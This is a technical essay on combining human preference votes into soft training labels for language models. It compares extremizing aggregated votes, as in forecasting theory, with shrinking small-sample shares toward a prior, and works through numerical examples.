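# Extremizing or Shrinking Aggregated Human Judgments Used as AI Training Targets

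## Two opposite corrections and what a preference label can mean

Developers train AI language models partly on human judgments. People read two responses that a model wrote to the same request and record which is better. When several people judge the same pair, someone has to combine their votes into a single number, the preference label, and may then correct it. Two bodies of research offer opposite corrections. Researchers who combine forecasts usually extremize, which means they move the combined probability away from a reference point such as one half. Statisticians who work with small samples shrink, which means they move an estimate toward a reference point because it rests on little data.

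Suppose ten annotators compare response A with response B, and seven prefer A. The raw share is 0.70. A common small-sample correction, which adds one imaginary vote to each side, lowers it to 0.67. Extremizing by a factor of 1.73, a value from forecasting theory, raises it to 0.81. If one response is right, both were equally likely to be right beforehand, and each annotator independently picks the right one 60% of the time, then the probability that A is right is 0.84. A developer who takes the majority verdict records 1.00. Later sections derive these figures. All five are correctly calculated from the same ten votes, so choosing between them requires information beyond the votes.

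### Probabilities, shares and log odds

An averaged probability is the mean of the probabilities that several people state. If three forecasters put a candidate's chances at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, their averaged probability is 0.70. A vote share is the fraction of people who chose an option. If seven out of ten people chose it, its vote share is also 0.70.

Forecasting researchers judge a probability by what happens afterwards. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a probability of 0.70, about 70% of them occur. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 0.70 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The base rate is how often events of a given kind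 occur, before anyone judges the particular case.

Most extremizing takes place on the scale of log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). One half has log odds of 0, 0.70 has 0.85, 0.30 has −0.85, and the scale runs on without limit as p nears 0 or 1. To extremize a probability p by a factor d, a researcher multiplies its log odds by d and converts the result back into a probability q:

log(q/(1−q)) = d × log(p/(1−p))

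For seven votes in ten, the odds are 7/3 and their logarithm is 0.847. Multiplying the logarithm by 1.73 gives 1.466, which corresponds to odds of 4.33 and a label of 4.33/5.33, or 0.81. The factor comes from *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021), a theoretical analysis of how to combine expert estimates. The recommended factor grows with the number of experts and approaches the square root of 3, about 1.73. For ten experts it is about 1.62, which would make the label 0.80.

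The formula above treats one half as the reference point. If the base rate is something else, with log odds b, the calculation stretches the distance from b instead:

log(q/(1−q)) = b + d × [log(p/(1−p)) − b]

This can reverse the direction of the correction. With a base rate of 0.80, a combined judgment of 0.70 counts as evidence against the event, and the same factor of 1.73 lowers it to 0.61. For preference labels, one half is usually a sensible reference point because which response is labeled A is arbitrary. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports an average judgment of −0.003 in data collected at NVIDIA, on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). One half is no longer the obvious choice if A always comes from, say, the newer of two models.

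### How a comparison becomes training data

Lambert's RLHF textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that developers ask annotators to compare responses because judging is easier than writing. It adds that the winning response is often only the better of the two, and both may be wrong. Annotators often mark a scale that runs from one response being much better to the other being much better, but developers commonly keep only which response won. This produces a hard label of exactly 0 or 1, whereas a soft label may be any probability in between. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* treats the soft label as an estimate of the true preference probability, and the simplest estimate is the vote share.

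Preference datasets rarely have ten votes on one pair. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for later work. They hired about 40 contractors and, to save money, collected only one judgment for most comparisons. In an earlier project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), using the most common verdict of three labelers instead of a single verdict raised agreement with the researchers' own judgments from 72% to 77%. The team still usually collected one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons.

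Later datasets vary in how many judgments they collect per comparison. MultiPref, a public collection of 10,461 comparisons, has four for each, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. The experiments in *ResponseRank* (2025) keep one of the four at random, because typical training data have only one. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), which uses the fraction of annotators who prefer a response as its soft label, needed at least two independent judgments per response to measure disagreement, and many open datasets don't have them. The large exception is Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues built from 233,319 comparisons in five countries (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025). Roughly 2,600 of its sets of responses have ten or more annotators.

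Some ordinary data cleaning is already a correction, one that strongly extremizes the judgments before anyone chooses a factor. Wang and colleagues gathered three to five judgments per pair and kept the three that agreed most closely. They dropped the pair if even those three were far apart, and otherwise averaged them and rounded the result. If the five scores are 2, 2, 2, −1 and −1, the share favoring one response is 0.60. Cleaning leaves only the three identical scores, so the pair enters the dataset as a plain "better".

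To learn from comparisons, most developers rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response y to a request x a score r(x, y), and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

Equal scores give one half, and a wider gap brings the probability closer to 1. Taking log odds of both sides leaves r(x, A) − r(x, B) on the right, so the score gap is the log odds of the preference. Forecasters extremize on this same scale. Multiplying a label's log odds by 1.73 makes the target score gap 1.73 times as wide.

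| Treatment of seven votes in ten | Label | Score gap that reproduces it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Shrunk toward one half | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Raw vote share | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Extremized by 1.73 | 0.81 | 1.47 |
| Probability that A is right | 0.84 | 1.62 |
| Majority verdict | 1.00 | no finite gap |

A reward model is a language model that developers have adapted to output such a score. They train it to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. They then train the main model to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no separate reward model. It derives the score from the model being trained, as *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes. The score rises with the ratio of the probability this model gives a response to the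 probability the starting model gave it. The Bradley–Terry formula then applies to these scores as before.

A model never fits one pair alone, so the last row of the table is less alarming than it looks. If people like the seven and people like the three each label many similar pairs, the minority's choices appear in the data as opposing hard labels, and the fitted probability can settle near 0.70 without anyone computing a vote share. Majority voting on each pair removes those minority labels before training.

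### Three quantities a label might estimate

The target quantity could be the share of some population that prefers A. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, treat the preference probability as the preference of the whole population and one annotator's label as a random draw from it. If that population is evenly split, a label of 0.50 is exactly right. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that when annotators supply evidence about community standards, the appropriate measure is a percentage rather than a yes-or-no label.

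Even on this reading, careless annotation can be a reason to extremize. Liu and colleagues model an inattentive annotator as someone who flips a coin. If a fifth of the votes come from coin flips, a population that prefers A by 75% to 25% will produce an expected vote share of 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5, which is 0.70. Recovering the 0.75 means moving the share away from 0.5. The size of the move depends on the rate of coin-flipping, which can't be inferred from the seven votes.

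The target may instead be which response is correct. If one of two answers to a sum is right, it is right no matter how many people notice. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) connects this case to epistemic voting, the study of voting rules that recover an underlying truth, where the best rule depends on how voters go wrong. Coyne likewise thinks a yes-or-no label is defensible for objective facts, based on the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet's reasoning that a larger majority is stronger evidence if voters err independently and each is right more often than not. The figure of 0.84 suits this target but would be a poor estimate of how many people like A.

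It is unclear how much preference data fits this description. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture accompanying the textbook, Lambert describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer, as with two poems about a goldfish. Developers can check sums and working code automatically. But a preference label can also be correct in the sense that it matches the designers' judgment. Ouyang and colleagues state that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, with the contractors following their written instructions. Coyne calls this role "extension", in which annotators stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every case. A vote that departs from the designers' judgment then counts as an error, even on a matter of taste.

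The Bradley–Terry formula uses a single number to represent both how likely A is to be better and how much better it is. Annotators can be almost certain that A is better when the only difference is a misplaced comma in B, but a label expressing that near-certainty trains the model to score A far above B. Anyone who extremizes toward the correct answer has to accept this or train the model in some other way.

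A developer might also want to know what people would prefer after careful thought. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of survey research and psychology to argue that many annotation responses are not settled preferences. Some people answer without having an opinion. Others form one on the spot from whatever the wording or order of the options brings to mind, and would form a different one next week. They argue that genuine preferences tend to stay stable over time and across equivalent wordings. They accept that many easy comparisons meet this standard, but worry about value-laden ones, such as whether a response is harmful.

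Removing the most inconsistent annotators from the study's data flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing annotators at random would also flip some close verdicts, and a consistent annotator may still be hasty, so the 18.6% figure doesn't measure how often reflection changes minds. It does show a limit of both corrections, because neither extremizing a share away from one half nor shrinking it toward one half changes which option wins. If seven of ten people chose A because it was longer, and four of those seven would change their minds on a second reading, the considered share is 0.30, which can't be reached by multiplying 0.70's distance from one half by a positive factor.

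A little evidence suggests that thought also makes people agree more. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Some of that agreement may come from politeness or one persuasive colleague. To the extent that it comes from catching mistakes in conversation, a considered preference would often be more lopsided than the first vote. That favors extremizing, but only where the first majority was right.

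Coyne describes another role for annotators, in which they don't estimate anything. A representative panel might have the authority to decide how a model should behave, much as a legislature has the authority to make laws. A seven-to-three vote would then settle the matter under whatever rule the panel uses. There would still be questions of fairness, such as whether the minority should have some influence on the result, but not of statistical error.

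### Votes and stated probabilities

Forecasting research has the longest record of testing corrections against real outcomes, but its correction factors are hard to borrow because annotators usually cast votes rather than report probabilities. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) explains why averages of stated probabilities are too close to 50%. Random error near either end of the scale has more room to push a forecast inward than outward. Forecasters also know that they have only part of the relevant information, so each gives a more moderate probability than the group's combined information would justify.

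An annotator who has to choose A or B cannot express uncertainty, so someone 55% sure that A is better casts the same vote as someone 95% sure. If ten people each think it 60% likely that A is the better response, their average probability is 0.60, but A's vote share is 1.00. Voting has already pushed each judgment to an extreme, so extremizing the vote share to offset caution would correct for caution that the votes don't contain.

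The vote share and the average probability can favor different responses. If seven annotators think A is better with probability 0.55, and the other three have spotted a serious error in A and put the probability at 0.05, A's vote share is 0.70 but its average probability is 0.40. A graded scale would preserve some of the difference in the annotators' confidence, unless the developer reduces the grades to wins and losses.

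Forecasters also find out whether they were right, so a researcher can try several extremizing factors on past questions, such as who would win an election, and keep the one with the lowest Brier score. A comparison of two condolence letters has no outcome to check against. Before anyone can test a factor on preference labels, they have to choose a target and find a way to observe it: a larger sample of the population, an answer key, or the same people's verdicts after they have had time to think.

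## Theory: why averaged forecasts are too cautious

In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Jonathan Baron and four colleagues argue that averaged forecasts are too cautious because individual forecasts contain random error and because each forecaster lacks some information. A different way of averaging can remove the effect of random error, but not that of missing information.

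### Random error and missing information

Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.90, or odds of 9 to 1. One forecaster reads it correctly. Another overstates the odds threefold and reports 0.96, and a third understates them threefold and reports 0.75. The two errors are equally large in log odds, but there is less room above 0.90 than below it, so the mean of the three reports is only 0.87. The median and the average taken in log odds both give 0.90. If the evidence had supported 0.50, the same errors would have produced reports of 0.75 and 0.25, and the mean would have been the correct 0.50.

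Baron and colleagues say that random error does not have this effect on the median or, "arguably", on the mean of log odds. The qualifier is reasonable because the effect on the mean of log odds depends on how people err. If two forecasters should both say 0.90, but one says 0.99 and the other 0.81, the plain mean is still 0.90, while the mean of log odds converts back to a probability of 0.95, which is too high.

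Missing information distorts the mean, the median and the mean of log odds. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) places experts on a spectrum from ignorance, where the right forecast is 0.5, to full information. Their average tends to fall between 0.5 and the best-informed expert's forecast. The median is also too cautious, because each expert's limited information justifies a moderate forecast, so the middle forecast is moderate too.

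In principle, a researcher can use this difference to separate the two effects. The median needs correcting only for missing information, so any further correction to the mean must be needed because of random error. Annotators who vote for A or B don't give a number on a scale, so their random errors are flipped votes, which also pull a lopsided vote share toward one half.

### Whether the forecasters saw the same evidence

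Two forecasters each give an event a probability of 0.70, and before either of them looked at any evidence it was as likely as not. By Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the prior odds by a likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. A forecaster who starts at odds of 1 to 1 and arrives at 0.70 must have seen evidence with a likelihood ratio of 7/3. If the other forecaster's evidence is separate, someone who had both pieces would multiply the two ratios:

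combined odds = 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9 = 5.44, a probability of 0.84

If both forecasters read the same report, the second forecast adds no information and the combined forecast should stay at 0.70. The correct extremizing factor, in log odds, is therefore 2 when the evidence is separate and 1 when it is shared, even though the forecasts are the same in both cases.

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, illustrate the problem with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. One coin is drawn at random, and two people each see a flip of it land heads. Both correctly report a 2/3 probability that it is the two-headed coin. The combined probability is 2/3 if they watched the same flip and 4/5 if they watched separate flips, but their reports are identical in both cases. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) notes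 that one joint pattern of calibrated forecasts can fit many different rules for turning forecasts into probabilities, so even a long record of forecasts may not be enough to identify the right rule. Choosing among the rules requires outcome data or an assumption about what each forecaster knew.

In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) set out when multiplying odds is correct. Each report must be calibrated, the forecasters must start from the same prior, and their evidence must be independent given the outcome. The last condition means that someone who already knew whether the event would happen could learn nothing about one forecaster's evidence from the other's.

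They also describe a case where the plain average is exactly right. If a question has two readings and each forecaster answered a different one, the probability of a yes is the average of their answers, weighted by how likely each reading is to apply. Annotators who understand an ambiguous request in two ways may be in this position, and extremizing their average would then be a mistake, however much evidence each had.

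### How the correction depends on overlap

Most forecasters have some, but not all, of their evidence in common. Satopää and colleagues model this with a large pool of small pieces of information, some for the event and some against it. The event happens if the whole pool sums to more than zero, which makes its base rate one half. Each forecaster sees the sum of one part of the pool and reports the correct probability given that sum.

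In the simplest version, two parameters describe the group. The first, δ, is the fraction of the pool that each forecaster uses. The second, λ, is the fraction of one forecaster's information that any other forecaster also has. The calculation uses probit scores, which come from the normal distribution and, like log odds, put 0.5 at zero and stretch the ends of the scale. For N forecasters, the best rule that uses only their forecasts multiplies the average probit score by α:

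α = γ√(1−δ) / √(1−γδ), where γ = N / (1 + (N−1)λ)

Here γ is an effective group size, because N forecasters with overlapping information need the same factor as γ forecasters with no overlap. The table applies the formula to ten forecasters who each use 5% of the pool and whose average probit score corresponds to a probability of 0.70.

| Shared fraction λ | Effective group size γ | Factor α | Combined probability |
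|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.10 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.86 | 0.84 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 3.84 | 0.98 |
| 0.0 | 10.0 | 13.78 | above 0.999 |

Overlap quickly cancels the benefit of adding forecasters. When λ is one half, the effective group size stays below 2 however many forecasters join. How much each person knows matters less here. Tripling δ to 0.15 at the same overlap raises the factor only from 1.86 to 1.97. Satopää and colleagues use overlap to explain why teams of elite tournament forecasters needed little or no extremizing, since teammates had already shared most of what they knew.

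The factor α is the best choice when only the forecasts are known. Satopää and colleagues also compare the average with the forecast of a hypothetical person who has all the forecasters' information. The factor needed to match that forecast varies from case to case and can take any value, even a negative one. Unless all the forecasters have the same information, it exceeds 1 more than half the time, so a small push outward will sometimes harm the forecast but is more likely to improve it.

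If the model holds, a researcher can estimate both parameters without knowing any outcomes, because better-informed people report probabilities farther from 0.5 and people with the same information report similar probabilities. Votes don't record distance from 0.5, so a researcher who has only votes can't use it. Overconfidence would also make that distance misleading, because poorly informed people would look knowledgeable.

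### Why an average of calibrated forecasts is not calibrated

The case against averaging also holds without this model. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, prove that a weighted average of differing forecasts is never the best way to combine them. They assume that every forecast is calibrated, that the weights are fixed, nonnegative and sum to 1, and that at least two forecasts with positive weight sometimes differ. Under those assumptions, the average is uncalibrated and too close to the base rate. The result applies to forecasts of quantities, such as economic growth, as well as probabilities.

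Suppose the two forecasters with separate evidence are each calibrated and always report either 0.70 or 0.30, equally often. They agree on 58% of questions. When both say 0.70, the event happens 84% of the time, and when both say 0.30, it happens 16% of the time. When they disagree, their average of 0.50 is right. Averaging lowers the Brier score from 0.210 for one forecaster to 0.193, but the correct combination lowers it further, to 0.181, because it uses everything the two know together.

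Satopää and Ungar's proof uses the variance of forecasts. Calibrated forecasters who know more give forecasts that vary more from question to question, because their knowledge moves the forecasts away from the base rate. A forecast that combines everyone's information should therefore vary at least as much as the most variable individual forecast, but an average of differing forecasts always varies less than that. In the example, the variance is 0.040 for each forecaster, 0.023 for the average and 0.069 for the correct combination.

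Disagreement determines how cautious the average is. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) measures underconfidence by comparing a forecast's actual error with the error its stated uncertainty implies. For an average, the gap is twice the expected disagreement among the forecasters. In the example, the average's probabilities imply a Brier score of 0.227, which is 0.034 worse than its actual score. The gap grows with disagreement because calibrated forecasters who often disagree must have different evidence, which makes their agreement more informative. This reasoning doesn't apply to people who disagree because their tastes differ.

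Other kinds of average have the same problem as the mean. Satopää (2017), in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, extends the result to any rule whose output always falls strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts when people disagree. This includes most averages in common use, and the only exception requires forecasters with infinitely large sets of information. Satopää also explains that the arithmetic mean gives shared information its proper weight but private information too little. Extremizing gives private information more weight, but it also gives shared information too much.

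Satopää and Ungar showed how much information overlap matters by simulating five forecasters who each used between 12% and 20% of the available information. When no information overlapped, the best-fitting factor was 5.0, and extremizing cut the mean squared error of a weighted average from 0.70 to 0.20. When all five shared the same 12%, the best-fitting factor was 1.3, and extremizing cut the error only from 0.79 to 0.78. The ideal combination reached 0.68 by adding four forecasts and subtracting three times the fifth, which came from a forecaster who knew only what everyone knew. Extremizing by a common factor cannot reproduce that subtraction.

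The theorem's most doubtful assumption is that forecasters are calibrated. Suppose two forecasters with separate evidence should each have said 0.70 but doubled their log odds and said 0.84. Averaging their log odds gives 0.84, which is correct without any extremizing. Tammet and colleagues show that if two such forecasters exaggerate their log odds by a factor of k, the right extremizing factor is 2/k. When k exceeds 2, this factor is below 1 and the average needs shrinking. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) study this possibility under the name anti-extremizing.

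### A factor for unknown overlap

People who combine judgments rarely know how much information the judges share. Neyman and Roughgarden therefore look for a factor that holds up in the worst case. An aggregator chooses a rule, and an adversary then distributes information among the k experts so as to make the rule perform badly. Their rule stretches the distance between the average and the base rate by a factor d:

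combined estimate = base rate + d × (average − base rate)

d = k(√(3k² − 3k + 1) − 2) / (k² − k − 1)

The factors of 1.62 for ten experts and 1.73, the limit for large groups, come from this formula. It also gives 1.29 for two experts and 1.53 for five.

Neyman and Roughgarden score a rule by how much of the possible improvement over the base rate it achieves. A rule that scores 1 does as well as someone with all the experts' information. With seven experts, picking one at random guarantees a score of 0.143, averaging guarantees 0.248, and extremizing the average guarantees 0.314. Their proof that no other rule can guarantee more covers only the case of two experts.

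The factor stays modest because it has to suit opposite situations. If the quantity is a sum of ten independent signals and each of ten experts sees a different one, the ideal factor is 10. If all ten signals are the same and every expert sees it, the ideal factor is 1, and a factor of 10 would be far worse than ignoring the experts. The best compromise between these two cases is 2k/(k+1), or 1.82 for k = 10 experts, which achieves only a third of the possible improvement in each. A factor near 1.73 is thus a hedge for when the overlap in information is unknown. If a group of annotators is known to share nearly all its information, the factor should be smaller.

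The guarantee also requires a condition called projective substitutes, a version of diminishing returns. Take any two groups of experts, A and B. Group A tries to predict the estimate that group B would make from its pooled information. If both groups then receive the information of another expert, i, group A's prediction must not get worse on average:

E[(Y_B − Y_B→A)²] ≥ E[(Y_B+i − Y_B+i→A+i)²]

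Y_B is group B's estimate, Y_B→A is group A's prediction of it, and "+i" means the group also has expert i's information. The condition fails if each of two experts sees a private coin flip and the event happens exactly when the flips differ. Each expert correctly reports 0.50 every time. If they shared their flips they would know the answer, but no correction to two reports of 0.50 can recover it.

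Neyman and Roughgarden's proof applies to the plain average of probabilities. For ten forecasters who average 0.70 on an event with a base rate of one half, their rule gives 0.82, while multiplying the log odds by the same factor gives 0.80. Their rule can also produce an impossible probability, such as 1.15 for an average of 0.90. Using log odds prevents this, but the proof no longer applies.

### The base rate as the reference point

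The calculation that turned two reports of 0.70 into 0.84 assumed a prior of one half. With any other prior, both forecasters have already taken it into account, so multiplying their odds counts it twice. Tammet and colleagues divide it out once:

combined odds = (odds of first report × odds of second report) / prior odds

Suppose the two forecasters have separate evidence and both give a probability of 0.70. If the base rate is 0.30, the combined probability is 0.93. If the base rate is 0.70, the combined probability is also 0.70, because neither forecaster's evidence moved them from the base rate. If the base rate is 0.80, it is 0.58, because both found evidence against the event. Doubling the log odds of 0.70, which assumes a base rate of 0.50, would give 0.84 in every case.

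Satopää and Ungar therefore define extremizing as movement away from the base rate. In their example, it rains on 20% of days in a region, and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. Pushing that forecast toward 0% would lower it, even though the forecasters have found reasons to think rain is more likely than usual. If two forecasters with separate evidence both said 30%, the correct combination would be 42%, whereas extremizing away from 50% would give 16%. Similarly, for yes-or-no labels, if 5% of a model's responses are harmful, an average judgment of 30% is evidence that a response is harmful.

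*Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* gives an example in which no correction that scales the average's distance from one half can work. One expert reports 1/3 for the first two thirds of a run of days and 2/3 for the rest. The other reports 2/3 for the first third and 1/3 after that. If both are calibrated, the event must happen on two thirds of the days when they disagree and never when both say 1/3. Their average on the days they disagree is one half, so scaling its distance from one half leaves it unchanged. The overall base rate is 4/9, and multiplying the average's distance from 4/9 by 4 gives the correct probability every day.

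The worst-case theory also depends on knowing the base rate. Neyman and Roughgarden show that without it, no rule for seven experts can guarantee more than 0.265, barely more than plain averaging guarantees.

Errors in the base rate can badly distort a combined forecast, especially when the group is large and its evidence is treated as fully separate. The odds formula for n forecasters divides by the prior odds n−1 times, so ten reports of 0.70 combine to 0.84 if the base rate is 0.68, but to 0.49 if it is 0.72. Multiplying the distance from the base rate in log odds by the milder factor of 1.62 gives 0.71 and 0.69. Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky report a related result in *Robust forecast aggregation* (2018) for experts whose signals are independent given the outcome and an aggregator who doesn't know the underlying model. As the number of experts grows, no rule does better in the worst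 case than always answering 0.50.

The simulation with five forecasters suggests that the ideal combination moves away from a forecast based on the group's shared information, which is a more precise reference point than the base rate. That combination adds four forecasts and subtracts three times the fifth, which is the same as starting from the fifth and adding each of the other four forecasters' departures from it. The fifth forecast reflected exactly the information that all five shared. The base rate is the reference point in the special case where forecasters share no other information, but annotators who read the same two responses may share a great deal more.

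### Conditions to test on annotators

A developer can test whether extremizing suits a group of annotators on a sample of comparisons with known answers. The arguments above require the following:

- The annotators are answering the same question. The developer can ask how each of them understood the request. If they disagree overall but agree within each reading, the average is the better label.
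- Their stated probabilities are calibrated, or too modest. Among judgments of 0.70 in favor of A, A should be right at least 70% of the time. If it is right only 60% of the time, their overconfidence may already have done the work of extremizing.
- Their errors are not mostly shared. Two annotators who are each right 60% of the time, and who err independently, will both be wrong on 16% of comparisons. If they are both wrong on nearly 40%, the second judgment mostly repeats the first.
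- Additional annotators bring diminishing returns. Adding a particular annotator's information to a group should reduce the error of the group's best estimate by no more than adding it to a smaller group within that group. A third annotator, for example, should help a pair no more than the same person would help either member alone. Neyman and Roughgarden's condition is stricter, but a group that fails this test fails theirs too.
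- The developer knows the base rate for the kind of comparison in question. Randomizing the order of the responses makes it one half for preferences between A and B, but not for labels such as "harmful".

The most direct test is to compare the average with how often A is right. If A is right on 80% of the comparisons where the average is 0.70, the average needs extremizing, and the gap indicates by how much. The Brier score or a similar measure suits this test better than accuracy, which would stay the same because pushing the average away from one half never changes which response wins. Tammet and colleagues note more generally that combination rules can yield very different probabilities and still lead to identical yes-or-no decisions.

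With votes, the annotators' accuracy replaces their stated confidence in the calculation. If each annotator is right 60% of the time and they err independently, every vote for A multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and every vote for B divides them by 1.5. Seven votes against three leave a net four votes for A, so the odds are 1.5⁴, or 5.06, and the probability that A is right is 0.84. If the annotators are right only 55% of the time, the same ten votes give a probability of 0.69, so the raw share of 0.70 is slightly too extreme.

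## Theory: why shares from a few votes are too extreme

Vote shares from small groups vary too much from question to question, whereas an average of calibrated forecasts is too cautious because it varies too little. If 70% of a population prefers response A, three people drawn at random from it will all agree 37% of the time, and A's share will then usually be 1.00 but sometimes 0.00.

For any one pair, the share is unbiased. If the true share is 0.70, the shares from many draws of three people average 0.70. But a developer sees only the votes and has to estimate the true share from them. A larger group would have split on some of the pairs that got three votes out of three, so the true shares for all such unanimous pairs average less than 1.00.

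### The shrinkage estimate

How much less extreme the estimate should be depends on the prior, an assumption about how true shares vary across the dataset. Statisticians usually choose a beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1. For preference pairs, the prior should be symmetric around one half because the order of the responses is arbitrary. A symmetric beta distribution has the form Beta(c, c), so only c has to be chosen. Setting c to 1 makes every true share equally likely. A larger c places more pairs near one half, and a c below 1 places more of them near 0 and 1.

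Call the true share θ. If annotators vote independently, the probability that k of n choose A is proportional to θ^k × (1−θ)^(n−k). The prior is proportional to θ^(c−1) × (1−θ)^(c−1). Multiplying the two gives another beta distribution, Beta(k+c, n−k+c), and its mean is the shrinkage estimate:

estimate = (k + c) / (n + 2c)

The formula adds c imaginary votes to each side. With c = 1, three votes out of three become 4/5, or 0.80, and seven out of ten become 8/12, or 0.67. The result is also a weighted average of the raw share and one half, with weight n/(n+2c) on the raw share, where n is the number of votes. With c = 1, that weight is 60% for three votes and 83% for ten.

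The version with c = 1 goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace in the eighteenth century. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) applies it to votes from three to six annotators on whether TikTok content is anti-immigrant. *VPO* (Cho, Park and Lee, 2024) uses the general formula to set training targets for language models. In its examples from an online forum, 101 votes against 9 become 0.91, and 14 against 9 become 0.60. The raw shares are 0.92 and 0.61, so shrinking hardly matters with this many votes. Almost all of the change from a hard label of 1 comes from using the share instead.

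### The cost near unanimity

As Cho and colleagues note, this estimate has the lowest expected squared error. That guarantee is an average over the prior, and for a particular true share the raw vote may do better. The raw share's mean squared error is θ(1−θ)/n. Shrinking reduces the variance but adds a bias toward one half:

error after shrinking = [nθ(1−θ) + c²(1−2θ)²] / (n+2c)²

For three votes and c = 1, the errors are as follows.

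| True share | Average shrunk estimate | Error, raw | Error, shrunk |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.030 |
| 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.070 | 0.032 |
| 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.053 | 0.034 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.030 | 0.036 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.016 | 0.038 |

Shrinking more than halves the error when the true share is 0.70 but more than doubles it when the true share is 0.95. The two methods have equal error at about 0.88. At a true share of 0.95, three annotators unanimously choose A 86% of the time. The raw share of 1.00 is then off by 0.05, and the shrunk estimate of 0.80 is off by 0.15.

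Whether shrinking reduces the average error therefore depends on how many comparisons are obvious. In a dataset whose true shares are all either 0.70 or 0.95, shrinking with c = 1 increases the average error if more than 63% of the pairs are at 0.95. Under Beta(1,1), only 10% of pairs are split 95 to 5 or more unevenly. A developer who expects many near-unanimous pairs should use a smaller c.

*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) shows this drawback on real annotations. Each item has votes from 100 people on whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli trained models on shares from a few of those votes and measured how far their predictions fell from the shares of all 100, using KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. With three votes per item, adding one imaginary vote to each of the three options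 raised the divergence from 0.160 to 0.209, while adding a third of a vote to each left it at 0.159. With ten votes, the smaller addition lowered it from 0.150 to 0.137, about as good as training on all 100 votes. Kohli acknowledges that smoothing may also have helped the training itself, so the results don't depend only on how accurate the labels are.

### Learning the prior from the whole dataset

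Instead of guessing c, a developer can estimate the prior from all the votes together, an approach called empirical Bayes. The general formula has a center m and a strength κ, the total number of imaginary votes:

estimate = (k + κm) / (n + κ)

The center is easy to set, because it is the overall rate in the data. If annotators call 5% of all responses harmful and two of three call this one harmful, a strength of 2 gives 0.42. Shrinking toward one half would have given 0.60, so correcting with an off-center prior can change the verdict. *DIAG* (2026), a method for generating preference data in mathematics, uses this formula to estimate how often questions on a topic yield a usable pair. It learns the center from the data but uses a strength set by hand.

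How often annotators disagree can indicate how far to shrink the raw shares. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) gives the example of a large set of coins, each flipped twice. If a quarter of the coins land heads twice, a quarter land tails twice and half land once each way, nearly all of them must be close to fair, since coins with varied biases would produce more matching pairs. A coin that landed heads twice is therefore probably close to fair too, even though its raw share of heads is 1.00.

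The same reasoning gives a formula for c. Two independent annotators disagree about a pair with probability 2θ(1−θ), which averages c/(2c+1) under a Beta(c,c) prior. If D is the fraction of pairs on which two annotators disagree, then:

c = D / (1 − 2D)

A c of 1 is right when two annotators disagree a third of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports researcher agreement rates of about 80% on the easiest comparisons and 65% on the hardest. These rates imply c = 0.33 and c = 1.17, so a unanimous share from three votes would shrink to 0.91 on the easiest comparisons and 0.78 on the hardest. A single prior for the whole dataset would shrink the easy pairs too much and the hard pairs too little.

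This method doesn't work with one vote per pair, which is how developers collect most preference data. If half of all votes go to A, every pair might split evenly, or half the pairs might be unanimous for A and half for B, and single votes can't distinguish the two cases. *Compound Estimation for Binomials* (Chen and Lei, 2025) avoids using a prior. It combines each raw share with the overall average, and possibly a machine-learning prediction for the item, using the weights that minimize an estimate of the total squared error. It also needs at least two votes per item.

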